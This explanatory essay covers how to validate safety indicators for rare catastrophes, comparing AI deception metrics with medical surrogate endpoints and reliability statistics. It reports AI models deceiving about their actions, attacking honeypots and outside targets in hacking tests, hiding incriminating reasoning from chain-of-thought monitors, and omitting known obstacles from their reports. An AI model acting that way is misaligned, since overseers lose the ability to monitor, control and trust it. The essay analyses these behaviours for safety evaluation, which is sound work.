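# Validating leading safety indicators when the outcomes they predict almost never occur

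## What it means to validate a safety indicator

A safety indicator is a measurement that people use to judge how likely a system is to cause harm. Airlines count unstable landing approaches, chemical plants count small leaks, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) count the test runs in which a model lies or breaks a rule. An indicator is useful only if it rises and falls with the risk, which people usually check by comparing it with accidents. For the worst outcomes, such as a reactor meltdown or a mass-casualty attack that an AI model made possible, there are few or no cases to compare it with.

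In August 2025 OpenAI reported that deception by its models had fallen by more than half. It counted an answer as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's internal reasoning or actions. On impossible coding tasks, the older model, o3, gave deceptive answers in 47% of cases and the newer one, gpt-5-thinking, in 17%. OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor checked each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

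We can't tell from these figures whether the chance that a model will one day deceive its operators with disastrous results has also halved. It may have halved, barely changed or gone up. To find out, we would need evidence of how deception in everyday tasks is related to such disasters, and validating the indicator means providing that evidence.

### Indicators, proxies and rates

OpenAI's deception rate is a leading indicator, a measurement taken before any accident that is meant to track the chance of one. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as deaths or crashes. The outcome is the event a leading indicator is supposed to predict, which here usually means a catastrophe. A leading indicator is available early enough to help prevent the outcome, but someone has to show that the two are related at all. A count of crashes needs no such evidence to be a measure of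 crashes, but it comes too late to prevent the ones it counts.

A proxy is a measure used in place of an outcome that is too rare, too delayed or too expensive to observe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, calls deception of users "a plausible proxy" for a model's general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of other safety considerations. That claim connects deception only with the tendency, so a further argument would have to connect the tendency with a catastrophe.

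A precursor is an event that went part of the way towards an accident but stopped short of it. An example would be a false report that led an engineer to switch off a safeguard, which a colleague then switched back on. A deception rate is not a precursor because it is not a single event.

Rates also need a denominator. This is exposure, the amount of operation over which one counts events, measured in units such as reactor-years, miles or conversations. OpenAI's percentages are rates per response, so if people send the newer model 2.3 times as many requests, it will give as many deceptive answers as the older one did. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs per unit of exposure, before anyone consults the indicator. Nobody knows the base rate for AI catastrophes.

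### Three claims in one word

People who call an indicator "validated" may be claiming that it measures what it is supposed to measure, that it predicts the outcome, or that changing it changes the outcome. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other two.

Measurement validity is the more modest claim, and the one OpenAI checked in 2025. The company tested its monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. It estimated that 81% of the conversations the monitor flagged were deceptive (precision) and that the monitor flagged 84% of the deceptive conversations (recall). These are respectable figures, and they support the claim that the monitor detects deception, but they are not evidence that its flags predict catastrophe.

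The claim that a safety indicator is valid can weaken from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Since OpenAI identified misbehaviour in this comparison by judging the chain of thought, fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that its misbehaviour was harder to see. OpenAI's partial answer is that a monitor that saw only a model's actions would still detect many highly destructive ones. This offers some reassurance about deleted databases, but less about misleading research results.

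*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies concepts from social-science measurement to AI safety policies. It defines validity as the extent to which a measure accurately reflects the intended construct, and reliability as the consistency of the measurement. It then treats the first safety policy of the AI developer Anthropic as a measurement model. The observable inputs include test scores and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The output is a safety level, which represents the AI model's catastrophic risk, a quantity nobody can observe directly. Researchers can check a deception monitor against conversations that people have labelled by hand. They have no labelled examples of catastrophic risk, so they have to test an indicator of that risk by how well it predicts outcomes.

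An indicator has predictive validity if systems with worse readings later have more of the outcomes it is meant to predict. This is the kind of validity that matters to someone deciding which of two models to trust. Only a record of outcomes can provide direct evidence of it.

Causal validity is the stronger claim that lowering an indicator's reading makes the outcome less likely. Developers need it whenever they train a model to do better on the indicator, because an indicator can predict the outcome well without being causally valid. Suppose models both lie about small things and take dangerous shortcuts because they put the task first. Small lies would then predict dangerous shortcuts, but a developer who trained away only the lies would improve the reading without making the shortcuts less likely.

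The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was about this possibility. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking problems and planted a honeypot, an easier target outside the assignment that they could attack to get the answer by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Ryan Greenblatt had investigated the incident that inspired the test, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The news outlet Transformer quoted him as saying that he did not find it encouraging to see specific misbehaviours drop from a high rate to about zero. OpenAI says it built no honeypot training environments to target this test, and constructed several of its other tests only after training had ended. This is evidence against narrow coaching but does not exclude it, since the training did penalise cheating in general.

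The system card also reports a related test with less clear results, in which the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra into simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet say how far this affected its behaviour. The next models did not improve on every measure of candour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's following system card, quotes the company's finding that both new models were more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

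### The ordinary test and its arithmetic

Where outcomes exist, the test of prediction is simple. Take two groups of systems, one with high readings on the indicator and one with low readings. Run both for the same exposure and count the outcomes in each. If the indicator has no bearing on the outcome, each event is as likely to fall in one group as in the other, like a coin toss. If the high group suffers events at R times the rate of the low group, the chance that any given event falls in the high group is

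p = R / (R + 1).

A doubled rate gives p = 2/3, and a tenfold rate gives p = 10/11. The statistical question is how many events it takes to distinguish these values from p = 1/2, which equal rates would give.

By convention, an indicator with no predictive value should pass the validation test at most 5% of the time (the significance level), and an indicator with the stated effect should pass at least 80% of the time (the power).

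Nine events are enough to detect a tenfold difference in risk. If the two groups had the same risk, each event would be like the toss of a fair coin. Nine tosses can come out in 512 ways, and 20 of those are splits of 8 to 1 or 9 to 0 in either direction, so chance alone produces a split that uneven 3.9% of the time, which is within the 5% limit. A 7 to 2 split would not pass, because chance produces one at least that uneven 18% of the time. If the high group really has ten times the risk, it has an 81% probability of having eight or nine of the nine events. Eight events are too few because only an 8 to 0 split would pass, and a tenfold difference produces that less than half the time.

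For smaller effects a standard approximation gives the total number of events N:

N = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p = 2/3, the formula gives 68 events. Because events come in whole numbers, the practical figure is about 70, which would split on average into 47 in the high group and 23 in the low group. An indicator whose high group has only one and a half times the risk of the low group needs about 195 events.

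The formula does not include the number of systems. Systems that never fail add nothing to the test, however many there are, and exposure matters only because it determines how long the events take to accumulate. In commercial aviation, that can be a very long time. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) cites the US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic accidents, which is less than one per billion flight hours. Suppose that aircraft with low readings had accidents at exactly that limit and aircraft with high readings had them at twice the limit. Seventy accidents across the two groups would then take about 23 billion flight hours in each group, or about 2.7 million years of continuous flight.

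One illustrative limit for AI is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If we treat this as 0.1 events a year for each system with a low indicator reading, and assume 0.2 for each system with a high reading, the test needs about 233 system-years in each group. With enough systems, the test could finish in a feasible time, but only after about seventy attacks on critical infrastructure, the harm the indicator was supposed to help prevent.

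All of this assumes three conditions. First, the two groups must be alike in everything else that affects the outcome, since otherwise the difference might come from something like riskier customers. Second, events must be independent. One flaw that brings down ten systems on the same day is closer to one event than to ten. Third, the systems with high readings must stay in use. If a developer withdraws them all, the high group has no accidents and an excellent indicator looks worthless. An indicator that predicts accidents under these conditions has shown predictive validity, but the causal claim still needs its own evidence.

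By the same arithmetic, developers can compare indicator readings with some confidence. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models and counted flags at severity 3 or above on a scale that ends at 4. Astra received 34 and Sol 73. A fair coin would split 107 flags this unevenly less than once in a thousand tries, so chance is a poor explanation for Astra's lower count. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The company says the monitor has only ever assigned this level in false positives or artificial tests, so even the indicator has no real cases at that level.

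### Key risk indicators and thresholds

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, use leading indicators anyway and base decisions on them. In risk management, a measurable proxy for risk with a threshold for action is called a key risk indicator. In the scheme that Campos and colleagues propose, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. It then pairs each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Each pair forms an if-then rule. For example, if a model's score on hacking tasks passes a set value, the safeguards must reach a set strength, and if they cannot, development stops.

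The numbers in such a rule come from a risk model, which describes the steps from an AI model's abilities to a harm. Experts might judge, for instance, which hacking tasks an AI model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company rose by ten percentage points. Those tasks then become the indicator. Its link to harm is an expert judgement, and is more explicit than the link between most benchmarks and harm.

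Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that numerical thresholds were rare. OpenAI has one for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met when a full generation of model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. The threshold is fairly good as a measurement, because a company can time its own progress. Its value as a prediction can't be checked, because there is no record of outcomes to show how probable a catastrophe is at a fivefold acceleration, or why the threshold should be five rather than three or eight. The reviewers found no company that had shown in advance that its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk below its stated tolerance. They assessed published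 commitments, not internal practice, and their scores predate Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026.

Developers can act on a threshold without being sure that a model has crossed it. OpenAI used biological tests as indicators for its High threshold, which it defined as meaningfully helping a novice to create severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could do this, but it switched on the corresponding safeguards. Using an unvalidated indicator this way is defensible as long as the consequences of a false alarm are acceptable.

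*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative and that the numbers that do exist often come from consulting experts. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, often base their estimates on historical rates of component failure. The report recommends if-then thresholds especially for risks that "have not yet materialized".

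That description still holds for catastrophe. Anthropic's first policy, as Kasirzadeh quotes it, gave the examples of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. No such event has happened so far. The ordinary test needs nine events if models with bad readings carry ten times the risk of models with good ones, and about seventy if they carry twice the risk. With zero events, we can estimate a likely upper limit on the overall rate, but we cannot tell whether models with bad readings are more dangerous than models with good ones.

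## Surrogate endpoints in medicine, where the outcomes can be counted

Medical researchers also use proxies for outcomes that are slow to observe, but they can later check the proxies against deaths, because enough patients die to count. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group and compare how the groups fare. When the outcome is death, this can take a long time. Trials of cancer screening commonly enrol tens of thousands of people and follow them for one to two decades (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025, *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*). Researchers therefore often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and call it a surrogate endpoint.

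Researchers can judge treatments by a surrogate only if it is causally valid as well as predictive. Many of the surrogates they have tested for causal validity have failed.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that patients with such arrhythmias have almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them, although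 no trial had yet tested whether they saved lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths. It recruited people who had had a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs while doctors recorded their heartbeat. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989, the trial randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so judged by the surrogate endpoint, the drugs had worked in everyone who entered the comparison. About half took the active drug and the rest took a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

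In April 1989, after patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months, the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) reports 56 deaths among the 730 patients on the drugs and 22 among the 725 on placebo, about two and a half times the risk. By the formula in the previous section, about 40 deaths are enough to detect a difference of that size, and CAST had 78. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

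Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were no more common in survivors on the drugs than in those on placebo, so these milder events gave no warning of the harm. An individual doctor could not have noticed it either. Among twenty such patients, the final death rates imply one or two deaths in ten months on the drugs and perhaps one without them, while the doctor would have seen the extra heartbeats disappear.

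The investigators continued with moricizine in a second trial, seeking patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped that trial early too. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

CAST's result contradicts the causal claim that a drug which removes extra beats also removes the danger, but it is consistent with the finding that extra beats predict death. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts the result for patients like those in the trial, but objects that doctors have since extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

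### Prentice's criteria

In the year the investigators stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). A measurement is a surrogate for an outcome if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let P(T | S) be the probability of the outcome among patients with a given surrogate reading. Researchers who apply Prentice's idea usually check four conditions:

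- P(S | Z) ≠ P(S): the treatment changes the surrogate.
- P(T | Z) ≠ P(T): the treatment changes the outcome.
- P(T | S) ≠ P(T): the surrogate predicts the outcome.
- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S): among patients with the same reading, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The last condition is that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment. Prentice wrote it for death rates over time, as λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t)), where λ is the death rate at time t among patients still alive, S(t) is the history of their surrogate readings up to then, and Z is the treatment. He also had to exclude changes in the surrogate that cancel each other out.

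To see what full capture achieves, we can split the outcome probability by surrogate reading:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

The sum runs over all possible readings s. Under full capture, Z drops out of the first factor, so the treatment can affect the death rate only by changing how many patients have each reading.

This condition is hard to satisfy because it rules out every other route from treatment to outcome, including routes nobody has thought of. Tumour shrinkage fails it if the cancer drug is also toxic, or if the drug also prolongs life by acting on cells elsewhere in the body. Prentice's main example was advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in screening trials. Among women without an advanced diagnosis, screening must make no difference to the death rate, so the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include nearly every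 cancer that might kill. Screening must also make no difference among women with an advanced diagnosis. That requires a narrow definition, because a broad one would mix cancers that screening caught at a more treatable point with cancers that it did not.

The condition is also hard to test. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, describes the usual method. Researchers adjust for the surrogate and check that the treatment's remaining effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant. But a small trial can pass this check because it has too few events to detect the remaining effect. The adjustment also compares patients who may not be alike. Someone with few extra beats on placebo may have a healthier heart than someone who has few only because of a drug. Randomisation makes the two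 groups alike at the start, but not the subgroups that researchers form from later readings.

Researchers can validate a surrogate only for the treatments they compared. Prentice thought that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. The reliability of cholesterol as a surrogate also depends on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials in which various treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. A researcher who knew only that a treatment lowered cholesterol could not have predicted whether it would reduce overall mortality.

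Prentice called himself "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogate endpoints. He pointed to a large prevention trial in which an intervention reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates with survival and still lower survival. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group can illustrate it.

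| Group | Reading | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Good | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Placebo | Bad | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Drug | Good | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Drug | Bad | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The drug doubles the number of patients with good readings. In both the drug and placebo groups, patients with good readings die at half the rate of patients with bad ones. Yet 120 patients die on the drug and 80 on placebo.

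A researcher who knew only the death rates in the placebo group would have forecast 60 deaths on the drug, since 5% of 800 is 40 and 10% of 200 is 20. That forecast correctly includes the benefit of better readings, but it leaves out that the drug also doubles the death rate at every reading, which brings the total to 120.

Real drugs have also improved a surrogate while making the outcome worse. Doctors gave quinidine to keep the heart in a normal rhythm after treatment for atrial fibrillation. At one year, 50% of patients who took it were still in normal rhythm, compared with 25% of those who did not. But it also raised mortality from 0.8% to 2.9%, according to a pooled analysis of six trials that Fleming and DeMets cite.

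We can rule out the paradox even if the surrogate doesn't capture the treatment's whole effect. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together are enough: better readings go with better outcomes in each group, the treatment shifts readings upwards across their whole range, and treated patients do better than untreated patients with the same reading. The treatment can then have extra benefits that the surrogate misses, but not extra harms. The drug in the table fails because its patients do worse than untreated patients at each reading. A researcher could not have learned this from the readings alone, however large the trial.

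Confounding can also produce the paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) attributes it to missing outcome data together with an unmeasured factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, badly damaged heart muscle might cause both extra beats and death. If the damage were the only link between the two, suppressing the beats would not prevent deaths, so even a slightly toxic drug that suppressed them would do more harm than good.

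### Comparing effects across many trials

Since one trial can rarely establish full capture, researchers usually combine many. From each trial i they take the treatment's effect on the surrogate, aᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, bᵢ, typically as logarithms of the ratio between the two groups' rates. They then fit a line through the trials:

bᵢ = α + βaᵢ + error

If the points lie close to the line, researchers can use a new treatment's effect on the surrogate to predict its effect on the outcome. This is trial-level surrogacy, which differs from a correlation among patients. Extra heartbeats correlate with death among patients, but CAST would appear on this graph as a point with a large improvement in the surrogate and a large increase in deaths.

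Reviewers often call the trial-level correlation r strong if it is at least 0.85. At 0.85, treatment effects on the surrogate account for about 72% of the variation between trials in treatment effects on the outcome (R² = 0.72). *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) found 65 published correlations between a cancer surrogate and survival. Only 15 were strong, and 34 were 0.7 or lower.

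For many surrogates in use, nobody has published such an analysis. Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined 37 surrogates from the FDA's list for chronic diseases other than cancer in *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024). They found no eligible meta-analysis for 22 of them. The meta-analyses of the other 15 covered 109 pairings of a surrogate with a clinical outcome. Of the 59 pairings with a reported r or R², 10 had at least one strong correlation.

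Some surrogates do pass. In stage II and III colon cancer, the time patients live without the disease returning predicts overall survival with a median R² of 0.92, according to *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026). Once the cancer has spread, the median R² is 0.55 for the time until it grows again, which researchers often use, and 0.33 for the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

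These correlations are less reliable than they look. Rebolj and colleagues pooled 57 cancer screening trials and found a correlation of 0.69 between screening's effect on late-stage cancer and its effect on cancer deaths. The correlation ranged from 0.58 for bowel cancer to 0.91 for lung cancer. Two earlier reviews, of 33 and 39 trials, disagreed about whether late-stage cancer could stand in for deaths.

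Three members of that team then tested the method on simulated trials, where they knew the right answer (Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy, 2026, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*). They first simulated screening that saved lives entirely by reducing advanced cancer. This made advanced cancer a perfect surrogate, yet the correlation across trials was only 0.61. When they simulated screening that reduced advanced diagnoses without preventing any deaths, the correlation was still 0.41. Chance is one likely reason, because a group that happens to include more people with cancer will have more advanced diagnoses and more deaths, whatever the screening does. Since a perfect surrogate and a useless one produced such similar correlations, a correlation of 0.69 is weak evidence that advanced cancer is a good surrogate.

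Sasieni and colleagues add that once a new type of screening has had enough trials for a sound meta-analysis, those trials are also enough to measure its effect on deaths directly. They recommend relying on causal reasoning and a series of smaller studies, while following up deaths for longer. For AI catastrophes, we cannot plot any points on the graph, because each point requires a measured effect on the outcome.

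### How regulators grade surrogates

A validated surrogate endpoint, one known to predict clinical benefit, can support traditional FDA approval of a drug. For serious diseases, the FDA can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", as *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* explains. The company must run trials after the drug goes on sale to confirm the benefit.

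A surrogate can be graded as validated on less evidence than the name suggests. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *Confirming Hope* that FDA officials used to describe meta-analyses of trials as the usual minimum for traditional approval. More recently, officials have said they consider a range of sources, including evidence that the surrogate lies on the causal pathway of the disease. Causal pathway evidence is useful, but before CAST many doctors would have said they had it for extra heartbeats.

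Agencies that decide which treatments a health service should pay for often rank the evidence for a surrogate at three levels: a plausible biological link, a correlation among patients, and an association between treatment effects across randomised trials. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* applied this ranking to 37 surrogates in cancer appraisals by NICE, the agency that advises the National Health Service in England. Evidence from randomised trials supported 11 of them and observational studies supported 7. Another 12 relied on clinical opinion, and 7 had no supporting evidence. Germany's equivalent institute treats a surrogate as highly reliable only if the lower limit of the confidence interval for the trial-level correlation is at least 0.85.

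Later trials have often failed to confirm the benefit predicted from a surrogate. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) cites a review in which only 14% of cancer drugs approved on surrogates were later shown to improve overall survival. The other 86% may still be useful, since a follow-up trial may be too small to detect a gain, and a drug can make patients' lives better without making them longer. However, some trials after approval contradicted the expected survival benefit, according to *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (2026).

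The FDA approved the heart failure drug flosequinan because it helped patients exercise when other drugs had not, but on condition that the manufacturer complete a trial that counted deaths. Patients on flosequinan turned out to have 1.43 times the risk of dying, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The FDA could accept an uncertain surrogate because a trial would count the deaths, but AI developers who rely on an indicator of catastrophe cannot run such a trial.

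## What can be inferred from zero catastrophes

A long record without a catastrophe is evidence of safety, because a dangerous system would probably have had one by now. How much safety we can infer depends on the exposure. People who certify aircraft, reactors and self-driving cars often have to decide before anything has gone wrong, so engineers have worked on this problem for decades. Engineers can estimate an upper limit on the rate of catastrophes, but the limit is often too loose to be very useful, and it doesn't show whether an indicator works.

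### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in every trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a catastrophe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

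p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3 in 1,000.

For a system that runs continuously, we can use a rate λ per year instead of a probability per trial. If catastrophes arrive independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the probability of none in T years is exp(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/T. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than one catastrophe per 10,000 years, we would need 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe, which would take a thousand systems 30 years. If one catastrophe occurred, we would need about 47,000 system-years.

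American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. The distance is about 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

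The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit. To calculate that, we would also have to say what we believed about the rate before seeing the record.

### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statistics begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown rate, and updates it with the data to give a posterior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this to a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They described the prior by two numbers, α and β, which act roughly like a memory of α failures in β earlier hours. The probability that the program runs for a further t hours without failing is then

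[(β + t₀) / (β + t₀ + t)]^α

A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0. The formula then reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t), so a program that has run for T hours without a catastrophe has a 50% chance of running for another T hours without one. For a 95% chance, the future period can be at most one nineteenth as long as the past one. For example, after nineteen years without a catastrophe, the formula gives a 95% chance of avoiding one in the twentieth.

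The flat prior also gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/T. This is the same bound as the rule of three, but it is now a statement about how probable different rates are, which is what most people want. It requires an assumption that is hard to defend, that a rate between one and two failures an hour is just as likely beforehand as a rate between zero and one. Another common prior, with α = ½ and β = 0, raises the chance of surviving another T from 50% to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that people can quibble over how to represent ignorance, but pointed out that this makes little difference when the evidence falls short by several orders of magnitude.

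A strong prior does change the conclusion, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on the prior. An engineer might want a median time to failure of a million hours but be able to test for only a thousand. With α = 1, the median after a failure-free test is the prior median, β, plus the test time, t₀, so the engineer must believe in a median of 999,000 hours before the test begins.

### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

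The aviation limit for each critical system is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in thirty years. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, such a strict limit for each one is not unreasonable. But without prior evidence, an engineer would need a billion failure-free hours to be even 50% confident that the next billion would also be failure-free.

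Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission should be one in a billion, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

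Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by finding and fixing faults until the failure rate falls far enough. Littlewood and Strigini examined test records from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers need another long run without failures to rule that out.

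Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on each output, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each program fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, at least two fail together in about three of every trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system has roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

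Engineers can't establish the independence by testing either, because they would have to observe coincident failures, which are as rare as the system failures they are trying to avoid. John Knight and Nancy Leveson did test it at failure rates high enough to measure. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several AI safeguards faces the same difficulty.

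Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, objects that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the 1993 results, which concern extreme requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. How much reliability an engineer can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made it more important to know whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

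Another reply is that we don't need to know in advance that a system will be safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes that regulators ask only for enough confidence to cover the first six months and the few aircraft that will fly in them. If nothing fails, the added operating experience supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a recent version for self-driving cars, in which cautious predictions of failure-free operation determine how far to expand at each stage. This approach is sensible when early failures are tolerable, but it is less reassuring when the first failure could be a catastrophe, because starting small limits the harm only if a small deployment cannot do much damage.

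### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have good reason to be 90% sure that a system meets its design target, but no reason to prefer one full prior distribution to another. When the data contain few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this choice by using only the belief that the assessor can justify and taking the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with that belief would give.

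Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to whether an autonomous car is at least as safe as human drivers. The assessor begins with a partial belief, a probability θ that the car's rate of fatal events per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Zhao and colleagues set ε at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, one hundredth of the human rate. The assessor then tests the weaker claim that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

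Infinitely many priors fit the partial belief, so the assessor looks for the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after n miles without a death. This prior has only two points. It puts all of the probability θ on ε, the highest rate the belief allows, because a car with that rate is the good car least likely to have a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because a car that narrowly fails the standard is the bad car most likely to have a clean record.

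Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence c that is consistent with the assessor's belief:

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Solving for the mileage gives, to a close approximation,

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

For c = 95%, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the goal is met needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs about 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

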